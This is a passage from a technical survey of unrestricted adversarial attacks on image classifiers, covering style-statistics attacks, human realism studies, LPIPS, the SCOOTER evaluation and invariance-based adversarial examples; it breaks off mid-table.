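Here x and y are one channel's activations for the photograph and the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those activations over all locations. Subtracting μ(x) and dividing by σ(x) removes the photograph's mean and standard deviation. Multiplying by σ(y) and adding μ(y) then replaces them with the painting's.

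Suppose a channel detects one kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean activation in that channel. After AdaIN, the photograph's activations in that channel have the painting's high mean, but they still peak in the same places as before.

The mean and spread hold less information than a Gram matrix, as in the earlier stripes example, but Huang and Belongie found that a loss based on either gave similar results.

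AdaIN produces activations, so a decoder has to turn them back into a picture. Huang and Belongie used the first layers of VGG-19 as a fixed encoder f and trained a decoder g on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. With t as the output of AdaIN, the training loss is

‖f(g(t)) − t‖₂ + λ · L_style

The first term measures how far the decoded picture's activations are from t when the picture is encoded again. The second compares the means and spreads of the picture's activations with the painting's in four layers. The trained decoder needs only one pass per picture, which makes the method nearly a thousand times faster than Gatys and colleagues' optimisation.

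### A decoder trained on pairs from the same class

Xu and colleagues kept this design but replaced the paintings with other photographs of the same class. Given two spaniels, for example, the decoder learns to draw the first with the channel means and spreads of the second. They reasoned that two spaniels have the same content, so any difference between them must be style. The decoder therefore learns how ordinary photographs vary.

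That assumption is only roughly true. One spaniel may fill the frame while another is a small figure on a beach, and this difference also affects the channel means.

For ImageNet, the encoder stops at a layer with 512 channels, so the attacker has 1,024 numbers to adjust, compared with 150,528 in a 224-by-224 photograph. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the encoder stops at a shallower layer with 128 channels.

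### Rescaling the mean and spread

The default version of the attack, feature augmentation, multiplies each channel's mean and spread by separate factors:

B′ = e^(τ_σ) · (B − μ) + e^(τ_μ) · μ, with |τ_σ| ≤ ε and |τ_μ| ≤ ε

B is the channel's activations and μ is their mean. Xu and colleagues set ε to ln 1.5 for attacks where any wrong label counts as success, so each factor can range from 1/1.5 to 1.5. For attacks aiming at a specific wrong label, they set it to ln 2.

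Take a channel with only four locations and activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The attack raises the spread and lowers the mean as far as the limit of 1.5 allows:

| Step | Activations |
|---|---|
| Original channel | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Subtract the mean, 4 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 |
| Add the new mean, 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 | −1.83, 1.17, 4.17, 7.17 |

The values are in the same order and still evenly spaced, though each gap has grown from 2 to 3. The attacker cannot raise the third value without moving the others, and this restriction is meant to protect the content.

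However, no picture could produce the new value of −1.83, because the encoder's last step replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder can only produce a picture whose activations approximate the target, so the attack penalises the difference between the target activations and those of the decoded picture.

### Mixing the styles of reference images

The other version, feature interpolation, uses a set of reference images to limit the changes. It replaces the channel means and spreads with weighted averages of the reference images' means and spreads, respectively. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

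Suppose two reference images have means of 2 and 6 and spreads of 1 and 3 in the same channel. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a mean of 3 and a spread of 1.5. The values 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose spread is about 2.24, become 0.99, 2.33, 3.67 and 5.01. The weights are the same for every channel, so the attacker cannot exaggerate one channel on its own.

Both versions then follow the same steps:

1. Encode the photograph and compute each channel's mean and spread.
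2. Change these statistics, decode the result and show the picture to the classifier.
3. Encode the picture again to measure the mismatch.
4. Compute the gradient of the combined loss, which rewards a wrong answer and penalises the mismatch.
5. Adjust the statistics, keep them within their limits and return to step 2.

Xu and colleagues found that PGD's fixed-size steps caused too much mismatch, so they used an optimiser with variable steps. The two versions of the attack performed similarly.

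Changing only the channel means mostly affected the background and the overall colour tone. Changing only the spreads affected relative colour and the shape of objects. Using an encoder that stopped at a deeper layer changed outlines and textures as well as colours. Channel statistics therefore carry some of an image's content, such as shape and outline, as well as its style.

### What people thought of the pictures

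Xu and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, an original and its attacked version, for three seconds and asked which was more realistic. People chose the attacked picture 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attack is largely imperceptible.

The 41.9% is an average over eleven strengths of attack, one of which left the style unchanged. Each strength had 50 pairs and ten judges per pair. The table covers six of the eleven strengths and includes the accuracy of the ResNet-50 under attack.

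| Largest factor allowed | Accuracy | Attacked picture chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (decoder only) | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| 1.1 | 51.6% | 48.6% |
| 1.2 | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| 1.3 | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| 1.4 | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 1.5 (default) | 4.7% | 35.8% |

At the default strength, people chose the attacked picture only 35.8% of the time, so they could often spot it. With 500 judgements per strength, chance alone can shift a percentage by about four points, which is too little to explain this result. A limit of 1.3 might have been a better compromise, because it fooled the classifier almost as often. (The accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 pictures.)

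### Comparison with the manifold and art attacks

In further studies, people chose between pictures made by this attack and by five others. Each cell gives the other attack's figure first.

| Other attack | Preferred by people | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, on a hardened network | 60% / 40% | 58% / 88% |
| Recolouring, Bhattad and colleagues | 33% / 67% | 100% / 100% |
| Hue and saturation, Hosseini and Poovendran | 20% / 79% | 64% / 100% |
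| Manifold attack, Stutz and colleagues | 27% / 73% | 100% / 100% |
| Art attack, Prabhu | 11% / 89% | 100% / 100% |

The manifold result is weak evidence about Stutz and colleagues' method. Their method had no setting for ImageNet, so Xu and colleagues rebuilt the attack on their own encoder and decoder. The original searched a code of ten numbers with a separate generator for each class. If the rebuilt version changes the encoder's activations directly, its code has about 400,000 numbers, more than the photograph contains. A code that large does not confine the search to a low-dimensional manifold, and many of the possible changes would look like damage to the image.

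The art attack was at a different disadvantage because it didn't use the gradient. Xu and colleagues tried several artworks and raised the interpolation weight until the classifier made an error, a procedure that would usually need a more visible change than a gradient-based search. The 89% to 11% result shows the benefit of fitting a style to the classifier, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of using channel statistics.

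PGD was the only attack whose pictures people preferred. It was also much less successful, so the two attacks made different trade-offs between success and appearance.

### Tests on detectors

A detector is meant to flag attacked images without changing the classifier. Xu and colleagues tested *The Odds are Odd*, a method by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that adds random noise to an image and measures how the activations near the end of the network respond.

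| Classifier | Ordinary images flagged | PGD images flagged | Style-attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 99.61% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 19.20% | 99.40% | 25.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged attacked images less often than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, it flagged them only slightly more often, and it raised too many false alarms to be of much use. The attack was not designed to evade this detector, but its images lack the unusual response to noise that the detector uses to identify PGD images.

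Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a detector that compares an image's activations with those of training images, flagged 5.42% of the style-attacked CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18. It flagged only 11.32% of the PGD images, so it was a weak test of either attack.

### Tests on hardened classifiers

Xu and colleagues also attacked five classifiers hardened against pixel changes. As a control, they passed each photograph through the encoder and decoder without changing its style. Any errors on these pictures would be due to the reconstruction. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

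| Hardened classifier | Original images | Decoder only | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84% | 84.81% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| CIFAR-10, PixelDP | 44.3% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, chosen label | 61.25% | 64.68% | 42.60% | 11.41% |
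| ImageNet, feature denoising, any wrong label | 61.25% | 64.00% | 12.50% | 1.25% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. PixelDP adds noise inside the network to certify the network's prediction within a norm ball. Feature denoising combines adversarial training with layers that smooth the activations.

In the control, the decoder alone hardly reduced accuracy on any classifier, and it raised accuracy on PixelDP and ImageNet. The errors must therefore come from the search over styles. When any wrong label counted as success on ImageNet, the true label was among the classifier's top five answers for only 1.25% of attacked images.

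The table shows that training against small pixel changes gave these classifiers very little protection against this kind of style change. The PGD and style columns don't show which attack is stronger at the same level of visibility, because their limits are in different units. Xu and colleagues say that they did not intend to show that their attack is superior.

### How far the decoder moves an image

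The decoder does not reproduce a photograph exactly, which affects how to interpret the attack's large pixel distances. The table gives average L2 distances from the original photograph.

| Classifier | PGD | Decoder only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, domain adaptation | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 1.51 | 1.85 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.47 | 1.85 | 4.72 |
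| ImageNet, chosen label | 19.48 | 44.98 | 69.07 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.24 | 44.67 | 54.89 |

In the last row, the decoder alone moves a photograph by a distance of 44.67, and the full attack moves it by 54.89. Most of that distance is reconstruction error, which does not help fool the classifier, so 54.89 does not measure the style change needed to cause an error.

The two distances can't simply be subtracted to find the size of the style change, because the decoder's error and the style change may point in different directions. The style change must account for at least 54.89 − 44.67, or about 10. If it is at right angles to the decoder's error, it is about 32:

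√(54.89² − 44.67²) ≈ 31.9

Both figures are larger than PGD's 9.24, so the style changes are still large compared with those made by norm-bounded attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder is shallower and the decoder reconstructs images more faithfully, the attack itself accounts for more than half of the distance.

The four attacked pictures at the start of the paper (a spaniel, an espresso, a balloon and a llama) are at distances of 20.75 to 28.55 from their originals, much closer than the average picture that went through the decoder without being attacked. They may be unusually good reconstructions or come from a different decoder.

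Xu and colleagues also measured the change in content. They removed each channel's mean and spread, then computed the distance between the remaining activations before and after the attack. With a perfect decoder, this distance would be zero for the style attack, because it changes only the mean and spread. On the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the distance was 25.13 for the decoder alone, 43.38 for the style attack and 41.71 for PGD.

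They take the similarity to PGD as a sign that the attack makes only a modest change in feature space. But the rise from 25.13 to 43.38 means that the attack also altered the pattern it was supposed to preserve. Some of its success may therefore come from the search exploiting flaws in the decoder. On ImageNet, the rise was smaller, from 214 to 236, when any wrong label counted as a success.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

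If classifiers fail because they have not seen such styles, training on attacked images should help. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of three attacks and tested it against four. The texture attack is from Bhattad and colleagues. The columns after accuracy give each attack's success rate, so lower is better for the classifier.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Style statistics | Hue and saturation | Texture | PGD |
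|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Texture | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Style statistics | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

For each of the three attacks used in training, the classifier trained on that attack resisted it best. There was some overlap between PGD and the texture attack, since training on either one reduced the success of the other. Training on the texture attack even cut PGD's success rate slightly more than the texture attack's own. Training on style statistics also helped against changes of hue and saturation, but it did little against PGD or the texture attack. (The appendix text says that PGD training helped against hue and saturation changes and not against the texture attack, which is the reverse of what the table shows.)

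Training on style statistics was the least effective against its own attack, which still succeeded 73.3% of the time. It also reduced accuracy the least. Training lasted 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other attacks, which could explain part of the weakness. Raising the number of search steps in the training attack from 50 to 200 cut the success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but 400 steps lowered it only to 73.3%. A deeper network reduced it to 66.4%.

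The PGD column makes PGD training look more effective than it would in a matched test, because Xu and colleagues trained with a limit of 8/255 but tested with 4/255. In contrast, they gave the style attack five times as many steps in testing as in training.

### Making the attack transfer

A poster by Xu and colleagues reports that the style attack transferred better than PGD to four other networks, with success rates of 48% to 68% compared with 30% to 62% for PGD. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) found much weaker transfer. In its tests, the original attack fooled an ensemble of three networks 54.2% of the time and an unseen network only 12.4% of the time. The tests used photographs that nearly all the networks classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes could not inflate the rate.

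Liu and colleagues made three main changes to the search. They randomly resized the picture at each step, added momentum from earlier gradients, and set a separate limit for each photograph. They raised each limit in stages until a second group of networks no longer gave the true label high confidence. The new version fooled the ensemble 95.5% of the time and the unseen network 58.3% of the time. Without the separate limits, the rate on the unseen network was 51.3%, so the resizing and momentum seem to have mattered most.

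They then tried the pictures on other classifiers, alongside a pixel attack with an L-infinity limit of 20/255. The table gives accuracy.

| Classifier | Original images | Original style attack | New style attack | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training with denoising | 80.3% | 73.8% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Fast adversarial training | 66.9% | 59.3% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| Swin-L, a large vision transformer | 99.1% | 90.7% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
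| A large EfficientNet | 99.5% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 78.6% |

The pixel attack barely affected the two adversarially trained networks, but the new style attack caused many errors in them. The pixel attack was slightly more effective on the other two networks. So the advantage of changing style statistics depends on how the target was trained, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' style transfer. The new attack also allows much larger changes than Xu and colleagues' default, with factors of up to 3.5, though in a shallower layer.

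Liu and colleagues won a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet with a pixel attack rather than the style attack, finishing ahead of 1,558 other teams. Human judges scored the pictures for meaning and quality.

### Limiting individual activations

Xu, Tao and Zhang, three of the original researchers, later took a less favourable view of how their attack looks. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, they call its changes quite noticeable because they spread across the whole picture. An early version of that paper, *D-square-B* (2020), points to a cat photograph that acquired a checkerboard pattern. Decoders are prone to such patterns, and Huang and Belongie had designed theirs to reduce them, so the cat's pattern may not have been a style in any useful sense.

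The new attack changes the pixels directly and needs no decoder. It limits each activation separately, according to how that activation varies over the training images, because a fixed numerical limit would be too loose for some activations and too tight for others. With a limit of 10%, for example, an activation at its 50th percentile could move only as far as its 40th or 60th.

In a new human study on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, people found the two attacks about equally realistic at one pair of settings. At those settings, the style attack succeeded 66% of the time and the new attack almost always succeeded. Unlike the style attack, the new attack does not separate style from content, because it can change any activation by a small amount.

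### Style statistics in training

In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of search to train classifiers, but run it inside the classifier. After an early stage of a ResNet-50, their method finds the most harmful factors by which to scale the channel means and spreads, then passes the altered activations to the later layers. Because the method uses no decoder, reconstruction error cannot distort training.

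The changes can also be much larger because nobody has to look at the result. The factors range from −0.1 to 2.1, so the search can almost erase a channel's pattern. When Shu and colleagues used a separate decoder to visualize such changes, one decoded image showed a zebra without its stripes.

This training raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, from 7.4% to a still low 11.9%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary adversarial training. It also raised accuracy on black-and-white sketches from 24.1% to 27.9%.

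An even simpler version works on the image's red, green and blue channels. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022) adjusts the mean and spread of each channel, six numbers in all, to train networks that label the parts of street scenes. A single gradient step worked about as well as several. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) warns that this kind of training can make a network's internal representations collapse if nothing controls the size of the changes.

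Pixel attacks and style attacks overlap, because changing only pixels can also disturb the statistics that Xu and colleagues change on purpose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, found that norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 shift channel means and spreads and make them vary less from one image to the next.

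## What the attacks preserve and how people judge them

Every attack described so far keeps something fixed so that the original label should still apply. The table compares what each kind preserves.

| Attack | What stays fixed | How the attack enforces it | How the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | Pixel distance | Projection back into the norm ball | A few well-placed changes can turn one digit into another |
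| Manifold | Membership of a class, according to a generator | A generator for the requested class, often with a limit on the latent code | The generator can draw the wrong class or an implausible picture |
| Art-style | Content features | A content loss, or limits on the style statistics | The features record shapes and layout, not whether people recognise the subject |
| Any attack with human judges | A person's label | Judges name the subject of the finished picture | Judges are slow and expensive, and they can disagree |

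The first three stand in for the fourth because a program can compute them at every step of a search, whereas people usually see only the finished pictures.

It also matters whether the safeguard is a hard limit or a penalty. The style attack by Liu and colleagues uses both. It sets a hard limit on changes to the channel statistics but uses content loss only as a penalty, so the search can accept a higher content loss if that makes the classifier more confident in its error.

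### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers on these attacks often call their pictures "imperceptible", "natural" or "semantic-preserving" without distinguishing four properties:

- **The true label survives.** People would still give the picture its original label.
- **The picture looks natural.** Someone who sees it on its own would take it for an ordinary image of its kind.
- **The change goes unnoticed.** Someone who sees the original as well notices no difference.
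- **The picture is statistically typical.** It could plausibly have come from the same source as the training data.

A picture can have any of these properties and lack another:

| Picture | Label survives | Looks natural | Change unnoticed | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog photograph after a weak PGD attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A red umbrella recoloured blue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
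| A cat covered in a patchwork texture | Yes | No | No | No |
| A handwritten 5 reshaped into a neat 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each property needs its own test. Asking people to name the subject tests whether the label is preserved, and showing them one picture at a time tests whether each looks natural. Testing whether they notice a change requires showing them the original too. People can't judge statistical typicality by eye, as the PGD example shows, so testing it requires a model of the data. The formal definition by Stutz and colleagues covers the label and typicality but not whether anyone notices the change.

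### LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference

Pixel distance is a poor guide to visible change partly because it treats each pixel separately. Blurring a photograph, for example, alters its look a great deal but moves it only a short L2 distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared network activations instead. Their measure is learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS:

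d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₖ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₖ − ŷ₀ₗₖ) ‖²

1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and record the activations in several layers l.
2. At each location k, rescale the activations to a total length of 1. This gives ŷ for one image and ŷ₀ for the other.
3. Subtract one from the other, multiply each channel by a learned weight w, then square and add up the results.
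4. Average over the HₗWₗ locations in each layer and add up the layers.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to set the weights and test the measure. For each one, a person saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and chose which of two distorted copies was closer to it. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Even without learned weights, AlexNet's activations matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 distance and 50% for guessing.

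LPIPS is calibrated to people's judgments of image patches, which were kept small so that people would focus on appearance instead of subject matter. It therefore estimates how visible a change is, not whether the image still shows the same kind of object.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS as a replacement for the pixel limit. Their attacker may use any image x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where d is an unweighted form of LPIPS. The stronger of their two attacks maximises

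L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The attack adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, to find a misclassified image within the limit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of every classifier tested, including those trained with an LPIPS limit, to 2.4% or less.

To test whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked picture for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They gathered about 14,000 answers on seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". L2 distance had a weaker correlation than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. However, a correlation between averages shows little about how well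 LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to any one picture.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it can also be fooled. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) takes two distorted copies of an image and imperceptibly changes the one that the metric ranks closer to the original, so that the metric ranks the other one closer. *R-LPIPS* (2023) tries to fix this by learning the channel weights from adversarially altered images. An attacker who works within an LPIPS limit follows gradients through the metric as well as the classifier, so the search could find visible changes that the metric misses.

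### SCOOTER's test of seven attacks

*SCOOTER* tests whether attacked pictures look unedited. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example more strictly than Song and colleagues do. The picture must keep the original's label, and people's average rating of how modified such pictures look must be close to their average for ordinary photographs. *SCOOTER* calls this last condition imperceptibility, but people never compare a picture with its own original, so a picture could pass even if the attack changed a red umbrella to blue.

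The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers kept those that show exactly one ImageNet object, that the target classifier labels correctly with high confidence, and that have no watermarks, borders or filters. This left 2,966 of the 50,000 photographs. The target classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, so small pixel changes would rarely fool it.

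Participants came from Prolific, a site for paid online studies, which screened for fluent English and normal colour vision. The session took about 18 minutes and had four kinds of task:

1. **Colour test.** Participants looked for digits hidden in five patterns of coloured dots. One mistake ended the session.
2. **Comprehension test.** After reading a guide to edited photographs, they had to pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers edited these by hand so that participants wouldn't learn the marks of any particular attack.
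3. **Ratings.** They rated 50 untouched and 50 attacked pictures in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
4. **Attention checks.** Six more pictures appeared among the others. Three were badly corrupted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more.

Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons. Everyone who failed the colour test had reported normal colour vision, though some may have failed through carelessness.

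*SCOOTER* also uses an unusual statistical test, called an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the two averages being compared differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap larger than that in either direction. An ordinary significance test checks whether the averages differ, but a small study can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that attacked pictures look real. *SCOOTER*'s analysis also accounts for each participant seeing a different random selection of pictures.

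The researchers based the 0.2 margin and the sample size on their first three experiments, drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each. The average rating of untouched photographs barely varied between most groups, and its widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the midpoint.

The six main experiments had 346 participants in total and covered three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. A seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, tested Liu and colleagues' style attack. Natural Color Fool recolours regions of a photograph using realistic colour distributions, and AdvPP uses a diffusion model to keep the picture's meaning close to the original's.

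| Attack | Type | Success rate | Attacked pictures | Untouched photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation, Hosseini and Poovendran | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
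| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Style statistics, Liu and colleagues | Style | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the seven passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that people can tell the pictures apart, but the smallest gap is five times the margin.

The two least noticeable attacks were also the least successful. Liu and colleagues' attack fooled the target with only 108 of the 2,966 pictures, partly because it had no access to the target. Natural Color Fool almost always succeeded, but often by spreading an obvious tint over the whole picture. DiffAttack tended to distort text and background edges. Participants also gave untouched photographs lower ratings when the attacked ones were subtle, as in the AdvPP, ACA and style rows.

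The attacks probably looked worse because they had to make larger changes to fool the hardened target. Participants had just read a guide to spotting edits, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling past the same pictures on a phone would. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 29. They rated only how modified a picture looked, so the results don't show whether the attacks preserved the true labels.

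### How smaller studies reached kinder verdicts

In *SCOOTER*'s review of earlier work, some papers on unrestricted attacks did not check image quality, and others relied on automatic measures. Papers that used human raters typically left out at least one safeguard, such as attention checks, screening, a description of the participants or a calculation of how many were needed.

The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues, whose preference scores appear in the previous section, asked which of two pictures looked more realistic. An attacked picture can win that comparison because the original is a poor photograph. People who can't see a difference have to guess, and their answers don't separate a mild suspicion from certainty, as a five-point scale does.

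People judged DiffAttack's pictures very differently in two studies. The eight participants in Shaar and colleagues' study judged 57% of them to be originals, but their average rating in *SCOOTER* was −1.39, between "probably" and "definitely" modified. *SCOOTER*'s hardened target may explain much of the difference. But eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and researchers who test their own attack also choose its settings, the attacks it is compared with and the pictures shown. The example pictures in the papers on cAdv and Natural Color Fool look less altered than the ones *SCOOTER* produced with the same methods. *SCOOTER* attributes this either to selective examples or to its tougher target.

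A full study costs about £215 per attack, so the researchers tried a cheaper substitute, OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o, which cost less than $5 per attack. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to about 89% to 95% of the pictures from four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

Automatic measures did worse. The researchers tested 15 that use the original picture, including LPIPS, and none reliably followed individual human ratings across the six main attacks. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 for the hue and saturation attack but about −0.06 for cAdv. The 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS is compatible with this, since they averaged over many pictures and asked whether two images were the same, not whether one looked edited.

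Natural Color Fool scored best and AdvPP worst on Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, which is the reverse of the human ranking. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because small collections inflate the distance and AdvPP had only 241 successful pictures, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Even so, the result shows that pictures people easily recognise as edited can get a good Fréchet score.

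### When a small change alters the true label

So far, the concern has been a classifier that changes its answer when it shouldn't. The opposite error is also possible: the subject changes, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named such images invariance-based adversarial examples. In symbols, x* is one if

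f(x*) = f(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where f is the classifier's label and o is the label people give.

Jacobsen and colleagues found these images with a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers but uses only a few of them, the class scores, to choose a label. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all thousand ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

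These images can be any distance from the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this makes the attack trivial if only the final label has to match. To attack a picture of an 8, an attacker could pick an image of any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. They therefore required the altered image to stay inside a norm ball around the original.

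Their program worked on MNIST digits:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly shift and rotate training images of other digits, and find the one that comes closest to the 8.
3. Change the 8 to look more like that digit without exceeding the limit.

One version limited the L-infinity distance. Another minimized the number of changed pixels, or L0 distance, by dividing the difference between the two digits into clusters of pixels and copying over only some of them. In one case, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

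Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit | Made by | New label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Networks defended against pixel changes classified these digits less accurately than an undefended network. On the digits that people relabelled at the 0.3 limit, the undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that limit never agreed with it.

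Even a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can keep its original label when people see a different digit. One defence came with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the network's correct prediction. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, agreement fell to 12%, close to random guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the true label.

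The spheres from Gilmer and colleagues' experiment show both kinds of error in a single classifier. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied one that measures a point's length but ignores 10 of its 500 coordinates. Take a point on the inner sphere whose ignored coordinates are all zero, and move it 0.83 along one of those axes. Its true length becomes

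√(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3

so it is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier still measures a length of 1 and answers "inner". In the other direction, a point can slide around the outer sphere until so much of its length is in the ignored coordinates that the classifier wrongly calls it "inner". An ordinary manifold attack would find only the second error.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a better radius cannot solve the problem. If ε* is the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true label, a norm ball with a radius above ε* contains images from another class. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must get those images wrong. A smaller ball leaves out changes larger than ε* that keep the true label, and the classifier may fail on those.

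In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by an L2 distance of 19. The brightened photograph in the earlier example was about twice as far from its original, at 38.8. An L2 ball large enough to allow that brightening would also allow the goldfinch to be replaced with a pineapple.

A different distance would help only if it followed the true labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class could label any new image correctly by choosing the nearest example. The result applies to LPIPS as well as pixel distance. Alignment is a demanding standard, though, since any two dog photographs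 must be closer to each other than either is to a photograph of a similar-looking wolf. A distance that isn't aligned could still be a much better limit than L2.

For colour photographs, too large a ball is mostly a risk at limits above the customary ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite defences that aim to withstand changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and earlier work in which changes of that size could blend one class into another. They give no such example at the customary 8/255. On MNIST, however, even training with limits below 0.1 made networks more prone to these errors than undefended ones. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method then available reduced these errors while preserving robustness to ordinary pixel attacks.

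## Defences and why robustness to one attack does not carry over

Xu and colleagues' cross-training results showed how much the choice of attack matters when training a classifier on images altered by colour and style attacks. The choice matters at least as much for manifold attacks.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in four ways: on ordinary images, on PGD images, on images from a latent-code attack, and on both kinds of attacked image. They then ran both attacks on every network. The rows labelled "ImageNet" in their table come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020), which used its own dataset, OM-ImageNet. That dataset has ten broad classes instead of ImageNet's thousand, and a generator produced all of its images.

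Each cell gives accuracy under PGD first and accuracy under the latent-code attack second.

| Dataset | Normal training | PGD training | Latent training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
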